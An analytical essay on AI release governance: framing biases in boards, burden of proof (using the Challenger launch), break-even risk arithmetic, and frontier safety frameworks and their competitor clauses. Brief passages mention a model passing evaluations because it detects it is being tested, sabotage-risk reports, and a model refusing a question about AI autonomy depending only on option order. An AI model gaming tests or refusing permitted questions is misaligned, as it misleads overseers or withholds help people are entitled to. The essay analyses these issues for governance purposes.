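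OpenAI gave a measured benefit more weight than an unmeasured doubt that proved justified. This could reflect a bias among its staff or a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If testers often feel that a new model is slightly off and are usually wrong, it makes sense to give their unease little weight. Outsiders would need to know how often testers had raised such doubts before earlier launches and how often they had been right. OpenAI also wrote its account after the failure, when the testers' comments would have seemed more significant than they did at the time.

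OpenAI responded by promising to block launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That gives a vague doubt more weight, but it doesn't change who has the burden of proof when no test exists.

### Doctors, traders and committees

Expertise may not protect a board from being swayed by how options are described. For *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, using real figures. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but about 10% of patients died during or soon after it, while none died during radiation. When the figures showed how many patients would live, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% when the figures showed how many would die. The doctors were no less affected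 than the patients. Tversky and Kahneman also report seeing the disease problem reverse the choices of physicians and university faculty.

The doctors in McNeil's study knew the medicine, but they were reading about a hypothetical patient. A doctor with a real patient has more time, can ask colleagues and will probably hear the figures in both forms. The same is true of a board that spends weeks on a decision. The study therefore shows that technical knowledge alone doesn't prevent framing effects, but it doesn't show that doctors treat real patients inconsistently.

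Professional experience can make people more sensitive to how results are presented. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Michael Haigh and John List offered students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade a series of favourable gambles. People who saw the result of every round bet less than people who saw several results together, probably because frequent reports showed them more individual losses. The difference was larger among the traders. These findings come from finance, but a staged release also splits one decision into several reviews. If each review makes the latest incident prominent, a board could become more cautious than if it reviewed the whole release once. That caution could also come from learning from the incidents, which is the purpose of the stages.

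Using real money has not removed the effects either. Tversky and Kahneman found similar results when they paid out a version of the bets with the $10 difference. But laboratory payments are tiny compared with the losses from a severe cyberattack, and experimenters cannot test stakes that large. It is still unclear whether very high stakes make people more careful or only more anxious.

Group discussion might correct a framing effect if someone restates the options in the other terms and the others see the point. But deciding as a group could also make the effect worse. Suppose seven directors vote independently, and each has a 72% chance of choosing the sure option under one wording and a 22% chance under the other, like the students in the disease problem. A majority would choose the sure option about 90% of the time under the first wording and about 5% of the time under the second, so the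 gap grows from 50 percentage points to 85. Voting cancels out errors when people err in different directions, but these directors have all read the same paper, so its wording pushes them in the same direction.

*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed the research on bias in groups and found no general answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased. The answer depended on the kind of bias, how common it was among the members and, above all, how the group reached its decision. A safety group could therefore do worse than a single careful executive if it only votes on a recommendation, or better if it argues over the evidence.

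### When the wording is information

Some researchers object that people who respond to wording are often being sensible. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argue in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003) that a description can carry information that the bare facts leave out. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, and listeners infer this from the wording. The safety team in the earlier example gave its directors a similar clue when it switched to reporting the dangerous requests that got past its filter.

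This reply is less convincing when the wording comes from a template or when staff have already stated their recommendation. Suppose the team writes in the paper that it favours full release. If the directors would still vote differently depending on whether the paper mentions 200 protected hospitals or 400 exposed ones, they are not inferring the team's opinion from the wording, because they already know it.

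David Mandel raised a different objection in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. If so, the two descriptions refer to different outcomes. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he made clear that the numbers were exact. Other psychologists dispute his interpretation, and Tversky and Kahneman had told their participants to assume that the estimates were exact. The objection is useful for a release paper either way, because directors can imagine different outcomes when a number is vague.

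Neither objection explains why 73% of people chose the pair of bets that was $10 worse in every case. A writer's hidden recommendation also doesn't explain why somebody chooses one bet and then puts a higher price on the other.

### Asking a language model

A board could also take advice from an AI model, or let one draft the release paper. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models have steady attitudes to risk. In the basic task, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. A model that maximises its average winnings switches to the sure amount when it reaches about 10 tokens, and a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount. The researchers repeated each question 50 times and then varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options and the wording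 of the odds.

Newer models were generally steadier than older ones and closer to maximising the average. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 did not move, while Claude Opus 5's moved by almost one token. Opus 5's switching point also moved by about one and a half tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, which is similar to the effect in Hsee's dictionary study. The study at one point describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite.

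Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. In one question, an AI system had to choose between a fixed degree of independence from human review and a gamble on a higher one. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the fixed option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they may be weak evidence of how the model weighs risks. But if a board asked for advice on an AI agent's permissions, the order of two paragraphs could determine whether it got an answer.

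Consistent advice can still be bad. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute much of the new stability to models computing the average payoff and acting on it. Among answers that chose the option with the higher average, GPT-4o ignored the surrounding story in 35% and GPT-5.6 in 93%. A release paper contains much that an average can't capture, such as legal duties and irreversible harms. Opus 5 paid more attention to such details, which made it harder to predict but may have improved some of its answers.

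The answers also depended on who would benefit and how much was at stake. Opus 5 switched to the sure option at 9.1 tokens when it played for itself and at about 8 when it played for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated both alike. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty grew from about 10% to 24%. A board that tried an AI adviser on minor updates would not know how cautious the adviser would be about a major release.

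Mikaelson and colleagues expect models to show framing effects like those in people, but they have not yet tested this fully. They also used only gambles with even odds. A release decision more often depends on a small chance of severe harm. Human judgement is least reliable in such cases, and the study has no data on how models handle them.

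## What should a board do when tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous?

A board can release a model without being certain that it is safe, as long as severe harm is unlikely enough. How unlikely depends on what is at stake. If a release brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a loss L, its expected value is B − pL. A hold is worth 0, so the release is worthwhile only if B − pL is greater than 0, or

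p < B/L

The break-even probability is B/L. In the earlier example the benefit was 100 and the loss 3,000, so the break-even probability is about 3.3%. That board faced a 5% chance of a serious flaw, which is why an immediate full release was worth less than a hold.

The break-even probability depends on the alternatives. It rises to about 4.2% if an undiscovered flaw would do harm of 600 inside the company while the model is held back. It falls to about 0.3% if the board could wait, at a loss of 10, and find out for certain whether the model is dangerous.

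### Two defaults, one set of facts

Suppose tests and expert opinion leave the probability of severe harm anywhere between 2% and 6%. A release is worth 40 at the lower figure and −80 at the higher one, and it breaks even at about 3.3%. The evidence doesn't show whether the probability is above or below that point. A director who thinks the company should release a finished model unless someone shows that it is dangerous will vote to release, and one who thinks the company should hold a model unless someone shows that it is safe will vote to hold. They agree on the evidence but disagree about who has the burden of proof.

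A board that always used the same default would at least treat similar models the same way. A board that followed the first director in March and the second in June would release one model and hold another with the same risks and benefits. The minutes of each meeting might contain no mistake, and only someone who read both sets would notice the inconsistency.

The directors could also decide without a default. If they think every value in the range is equally likely, they can use the average, 4%, and hold the model. Comparing the worst mistakes gives the same answer, since releasing at 6% would lose 80, while holding at 2% would give up only 40. With a range of 1% to 4%, both methods favor release, because the average is 2.5%, and releasing at 4% would lose only 20, while holding at 1% would give up 70. However, the ends of such a range are usually guesses. Lowering the upper end of the first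 range from 6% to 4% would change the decision from hold to release, and a team that wants to launch can probably find an argument for doing that.

### The night before the Challenger launch

In January 1986, the burden of proof in a space shuttle launch decision reversed in a single evening. The case is useful here because the participants described it under questioning in far more detail than any AI developer has published about its own meetings.

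Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned on January 27 that the launch site might be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past some of them. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

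George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch and that the shuttle might not fly until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Their senior manager, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching. The next morning the seals in one booster joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

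Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it tried to prove the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. People on the call asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, to quantify his concern, and he told them he had no data to do so. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of the seals had held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

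Under the break-even rule, those who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. In its first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later the next day. If that delay would have been enough, launching in the morning saved only a few hours and risked the shuttle and its crew, so even a very small probability of failure should have stopped the launch. A delay until April, which Mulloy feared, would have raised the benefit of launching, but hardly enough to justify requiring proof of danger.

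The burden of proof does not fully explain Thiokol's decision. Gas had also got past the seals on a flight launched at 75°F, which weakened the argument that cold caused the leaks, and Thiokol's managers discussed tests in which badly cut O-rings had still sealed. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Lund explained his decision after the disaster, when he may have found it easier to admit confusion about roles than giving in to pressure. But Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch to the end, also said that the burden of proof had been reversed.

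NASA had been shifting the burden of proof for months. After a seal failed on a 1985 flight, it placed a constraint on later launches, and Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The constraint should have required someone to show that the joints were safe before each launch, but waiving it had become routine paperwork. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

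### Treating a model as dangerous before anyone knows

AI developers have often responded to doubt by releasing a model with stronger safeguards, which can let a board decide without settling how dangerous the model is. Suppose safeguards in the example prevent three-quarters of the severe harm but reduce the benefit of release from 100 to 90. The probability of severe harm falls from between 2% and 6% to between 0.5% and 1.5%. The break-even probability is now 3%, which is above the whole range, so the board can release the model without knowing where in the range the true probability lies.

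Anthropic applied a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the requirement also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold, so anyone who wanted the weaker protections had to show that the model was far enough below it.

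The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had met that standard. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concludes that the company "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, and notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it was certain to need them. The protections included classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. These used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

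A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model reaching the level differed from Anthropic treating it as if it had. In practice, the difference was that Anthropic could remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, wrote nine months later that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial, and could not make a good enough case that it was low (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He calls this the "grey zone" and expects AI developers to be in it for a long time.

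OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. The next month, as a precaution, it applied the "High" rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over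 potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI took these precautions weeks before it released Astra in September with the model's strongest cyber functions restricted.

These statements put the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe, but they do not define how much doubt is enough. No test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% or a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could use the phrase for one model and declare another safe at the same level of doubt. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As an additional check, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the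 model. This decision may be consistent with the one on Opus 4, because Anthropic had not reached a conclusion about that model. Without a stated level of confidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence for Opus 4.6 was stronger or the company had accepted more doubt.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A precautionary rating is easiest to give when the safeguards are ready and cheap. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company 50 in delay and safeguards and would prevent a 4% chance of a loss of 3,000. The expected harm avoided is 120, so society gains a net 70. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, it avoids 12 but pays 50, so it is better off by 38 if it doesn't make the declaration.

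This can affect the rating even if everyone is honest, because staff decide which tests count, how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities and how to read a borderline score. Anthropic's policy until February 2026 would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next capability thresholds for weapons or automated AI research. Karnofsky, writing from inside the company, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked those capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

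His account is valuable because companies rarely admit such pressure. But Karnofsky also led the rewrite of the policy, so he had a reason to emphasise the old one's faults. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, accept that the incentive existed and identify a related one. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. If it had used that exception, Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

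Milder consequences for a declaration would reduce the pressure, and Karnofsky argues that a company can describe its risks more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion does not trigger an unreasonable penalty. But milder consequences would also give staff less reason to prepare. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because many teams had to cooperate to meet its requirement. Williams and Freund add that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a pause, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

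A board could also reduce the incentive by increasing safeguards gradually as the evidence of danger grows. If a model just below a threshold needs no safeguards and one just above it needs a year's delay, the whole delay depends on a single judgement. If each step adds only a few weeks' delay or one more safeguard, staff gain less by understating the danger in any one result. Where a high danger rating brings few restrictions and attracts publicity, a company may instead gain by exaggerating the danger, as some academics suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2.

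### Testing until the model passes

A company that would lose money if its model failed a test has a reason to repeat the test until the model passes. Suppose one pass is enough for approval, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each independent test. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so it has a 49% chance of being approved within three attempts. With ten attempts, the chance of approval rises to 89%.

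Retesting can still be reasonable, because sound models sometimes fail. If a sound model passes 90% of the time, the rule for combining the results makes a large difference:

| Rule | Dangerous model approved | Sound model approved |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 90% |
| Up to three tests, one pass is enough | 49% | 99.9% |
| Three tests, two passes needed | 10% | 97% |

Requiring two passes out of three makes both kinds of mistake less common than a single test does. The board has to choose the rule before it sees any results, and staff have to report every attempt.

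If the board starts with a 4% estimate that the model is dangerous and the model passes the only test it takes, the estimate falls to about 0.9%. If the model fails twice and then passes, the estimate rises to about 37%. In the second case, a board that sees only the pass would believe the risk is well below the break-even probability when it is more than ten times that probability.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and the model stays the same. If staff fix a fault between attempts, the earlier failures are weaker evidence about the new version, though the fix may have trained the model to pass that test without removing the danger. If the model passes because it detects that it is being tested, it will probably detect the next attempt too, so repeating the test adds little and a different test would be more informative.

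The same arithmetic applies to meetings. If a board has a 20% chance of approving a flawed proposal each time and staff may resubmit it unchanged, the board has about a 50% chance of approving it within three meetings. At Thiokol, managers decided again within an hour on almost the same data, and NASA's senior officials received only the decision in favour of launching as the company's recommendation.

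### Should the board estimate the risk directly?

The break-even probability is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Most developers use capability thresholds instead, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon. A risk threshold would limit how much a release could raise the probability that someone succeeds in making one. That probability also depends on how many people would try, what safeguards would stop them and how well society can defend itself.

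Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see two advantages of risk thresholds that bear on consistency. A company can express cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid tolerating far more danger from one than from the other. It also decides how much risk is acceptable before it learns the estimate for a particular model, which makes it harder to excuse a high estimate afterwards. Other industries routinely set such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

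Aviation has long records of how aircraft fail, but AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, a poor understanding of why models fail and little information about the people who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. Risk estimates should inform a release decision but not determine it. They also warn that a strict limit on risk would encourage companies to produce low estimates. Companies that have a reason not to declare a capability threshold crossed would then have a reason to report a risk of 3% instead of 4%.

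The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* likewise calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, because developers can measure them more easily. The forum represents AI developers, who may prefer a standard that doesn't oblige them to publish a probability of disaster, but the independent researchers make the same point about measurement.

A board that uses a capability threshold still has to judge the risk. When it decides that a model with a certain ability needs certain safeguards, it assumes that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if no one writes down a number. Copying an acceptable level from elsewhere would not settle which level to use, because levels differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the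 industry and country.

Poor estimates are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one model meets a limit. If a team's estimates are always three times too high, a model with a true risk of 1.5% will appear to have a 4.5% risk, and the board will wrongly hold it. But the team will still rank that model as safer than one with a true risk of 3%, and the board can ask why it approved the riskier one. The comparison works only if the errors are similar from model to model, so the team should use the same method each time and record any changes to it.

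The board can also decide in advance what to do when a risk estimate is uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require the company to notify the board or a regulator, or to run another round of tests with outside evaluators. In the example, the directors could require those outside tests whenever any part of the estimated range is above 3.3%. A range of 2% to 6% would then lead to outside tests in both March and June, even if the directors still disagreed about who had the burden of proof.

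## Do release rules hold when competitors move or the rules begin to bind?

A board can set an absolute or a marginal limit on risk. An absolute limit bars it from releasing any model above a fixed level of risk, whatever rivals have done. A marginal limit bars it from adding more than a set amount to existing risk, so the highest risk it can accept rises with each release.

If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, and developers use the full allowance each time, the highest risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual build-up "risk creep". An absolute limit of 1.5 times the starting level would stop the series after the fourth release, at 1.46 times, because a fifth would reach 1.61.

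A board that approved all ten steps would have applied the same rule each time. But it would probably have refused a single release that raised the risk by 160%, so its decision depends on how developers divide the increase among releases. Cutting the allowance to 5% would only delay the same total increase until about the twentieth release.

### When a rival's release is a good reason

Withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download another that gives attackers the same help, and it deprives users of the model's benefits. An absolute limit would still forbid the release. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that it does not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

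This argument holds if the rival's model has the same dangerous ability, reaches the same people, has no better safeguards and will stay available whatever the developer decides. Published weights meet the last condition because nobody can recall them. A hosted model may not meet it, because its developer could withdraw it or a government could restrict it. Withdrawing that model would be much less useful if a second model with the same ability were available.

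The argument can also become circular. Suppose two developers have similar models, and each counts all the benefits and harms to society. One release would bring a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of a disaster that causes harm of 3,000. A second release would add a benefit of only 50, because the models partly duplicate each other, and would raise the chance of disaster to 6%.

| | Benefit | Expected harm | Total |
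|---|---|---|---|
| Neither developer releases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One releases | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| Both release | 150 | 180 | −30 |

Once one developer has released its model, the other is right to follow, because the total improves from −50 to −30. After that, withdrawing either model alone would make things worse, but withdrawing both would bring the total to 0. Each developer's calculation is correct only if the other's decision is fixed. If each releases because it expects the other to, neither decision is fixed, and they end up with a result that neither wanted.

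### What the competitor clauses allow

Several developers include marginal risk in their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

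The requirement to stay more protective would stop two developers that both had it from taking turns undercutting each other, because neither could drop to the other's level. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third developer with no such rule. The condition on overall risk might prevent that, though OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. If it judged each change separately, it could approve a long series of small increases.

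OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when it designated Astra its first Critical model. It had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's competitor clause has broadened over time. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to keep more conservative safeguards than that developer and press the US government to regulate.

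That version allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI must confirm that the triggering event has already happened. Two developers with Anthropic's clause could each predict that the other was about to cross a threshold and prepare to lower their own safeguards before either had crossed it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, reversed its default for future models. Previously, Anthropic planned strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. Now it plans weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It will also try to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. The two defaults might often lead to the same safeguards if everyone knew what rivals were doing. The change matters most when nobody knows, because the default then determines the outcome, as it did for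 the two directors who disagreed about the burden of proof. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and its summaries of those revisions list no change to these provisions.

Meta's test depends on competitors even more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's condition that a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta compares its model with existing tools, including other frontier models. A dangerous model would therefore meet the test if Meta finished it a week before a rival finished a similar one, but might not if Meta finished it a week after. On a literal reading, neither model would be unique once both existed, although an attacker would need only one of them.

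The same model could therefore receive different ratings on different dates. That can be consistent, because a rival's release can change what a developer's own release would add. To judge whether it is, an outsider would need to know which rival model the board used for comparison, who could use that model and how well its safeguards worked. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses link developers' standards, so when one company lowers its safeguards, the baseline falls for the others.

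### Why a good rule becomes unattractive

Besides competition, a developer might abandon a rule because it looks like a mistake when the time comes to apply it, even if it was worth committing to in advance.

Suppose a board is considering a promise to hold its next model if the safeguards aren't ready by the launch date. Launching with safeguards would be worth 90 to the company, launching without them would be worth 20, and holding the model would be worth 0. Without the promise, staff have a 50% chance of finishing the safeguards in time, so the launch is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 on average. With the promise, managers give the work priority and the chance rises to 90%. If the board keeps its word, the promise brings the average to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81.

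The promise is clearly worth making. But if the safeguards are late, the board must choose between launching, which is worth 20, and not launching, which is worth 0, and it will be tempted to launch. By then the promise has already made staff work faster, and keeping it would only lose the board 20. If staff expect the board to give in, they won't work any faster, and the plan is worth only 55 again. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The board knew in advance that the safeguards might be late, so the delay gives it no new reason to change its mind.

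Keeping such a promise does more harm if something unforeseen happens. For example, a rival might release a dangerous model with no safeguards, and hospitals might urgently need the model covered by the promise to defend themselves. The board could write exceptions for such cases, but staff and rivals would then expect it to use them. The board also has to write the rule before it knows which safeguards a future model will need. If it leaves them undefined, it can later define them as whatever it has managed to build.

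### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's policy was originally a set of promises that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would apply specified safeguards or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had hoped these promises would push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies and create agreement about the risks. Anthropic also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models became dangerous enough to need safeguards that no company could provide alone.

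By Anthropic's own account, the first two hopes largely came true and the other two mostly did not. Its staff built stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them, which gave Anthropic a weak case for asking others to act. Its laboratory trial on biological risk did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the American government prioritized competitiveness and growth.

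Some of the safeguards planned for later models also looked unattainable. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights. It considers that level "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic writes that it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

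Anthropic removed the language in its policy that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It now recommends that the whole industry protect against theft by states, but no longer promises to do so itself. According to Williams and Freund, these changes lowered none of the safeguards already in place, and Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

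In return, the company added Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of explicitly nonbinding goals. The reports must cover the overall risk, the marginal risk and the reasons for going ahead, and they include powerful models that only staff use. If a decision relies partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

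Anthropic's goals are easier to check than a vague promise about models far in the future, but they can be easy to meet. By April 2026, Anthropic had marked two of them as achieved. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could achieve whether or not the research succeeded. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

In his post on version 3.0 of the policy, Karnofsky says the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He argues that the old promise gave the company reasons to understate its models' abilities, and that it assumed help that never came. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". He also argues that the highest level of security is out of reach for now.

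Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk. They say many people had taken the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them, so some now trust its other promises less. Other companies could cite the change to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. If regulation is the only solution, as Anthropic's argument implies, they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They also suggest promises it could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a set capability level.

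They still came to a more favourable view. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, left it in place but used the competitor clause to escape it, or dropped it openly and offered more information instead. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy.

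That comparison leaves out a narrower promise Anthropic could have made, which would have dropped the pause for safeguards it cannot build alone but kept it for those it already has. Instead, as Williams and Freund note, it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it could no longer meet the commitments it calls unconditional. Anthropic has since delayed its next pretraining run although no rule required it to, so it was still willing to stop after removing the promise. But nobody outside the company can predict when it will do so again.

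### Changing a rule while a model waits

Anthropic explained its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that two other companies weakened some commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced a research automation threshold that gave an example figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with one that had no number. It also began to allow "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" as a justification for deployment.

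Two companies are too few to establish a trend across the industry. The study measured what the frameworks contained, and a company can write a vaguer document while becoming more careful in practice. Some of the original commitments may also have been mistakes, but unless a company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

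OpenAI moved to change its rules when one of them may already have applied to a model. Its 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI left that standard undefined and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, Constantin reports, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

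OpenAI therefore had to write the standard for ending a halt while its most valuable unreleased model depended on it. The company paused some work, including its largest training run. But it rated Astra Critical only on September 1, in the same post that set out the safeguards for a model with that rating, so on a literal reading the duty to halt may never have applied.

The timing doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards. The known August changes made its rules stricter, including by requiring monitoring of its most capable models, and in November OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A company that discovers a gap in its rules should close it promptly, even if a model is waiting for release. But a board with a model waiting has a strong reason to prefer a standard that the model can meet, and outsiders can't see how much that influenced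 the result.

One way to judge such a change is to ask whether the board would have approved it before anyone knew which model it would affect. The compulsory monitoring easily passes this test because it makes every powerful model more expensive to train. A new rule would probably fail if it happened to fit one finished model and nobody could have given a reason for it a year earlier.

Version 3.0 gives a mixed result. The reasons based on the state of American politics, the limits of testing and the difficulty of stopping state hackers apply to any future model, so a board could have accepted them without knowing which model came next. The change to the threshold for automated AI research is harder to defend. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable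 level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided, though with less confidence than for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year, and dropped the promise to make such an argument.

Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the rewrite, such as finding that the old threshold depended too much on subjective judgement. It was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, and a rewrite of this size must have begun well before February 10. But by that date the company knew which models were close to the old threshold, so it could no longer make the decision without knowing whom it would help.

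In a smaller case, Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its stronger security standard no longer had to protect against some kinds of insider. That same month, it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. The exclusion may have been sensible, since a company can hardly defend itself against every trusted employee, but that was equally true when Anthropic wrote the standard.

The test can detect a rule made to fit a particular model, but it can't show that a rule is safe, because directors might have approved a bad rule without knowing about the model. The right rule can also fail the test if a model reveals a danger that nobody had imagined, since the board could not have approved that rule without knowing about the model.

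### One limit for every developer

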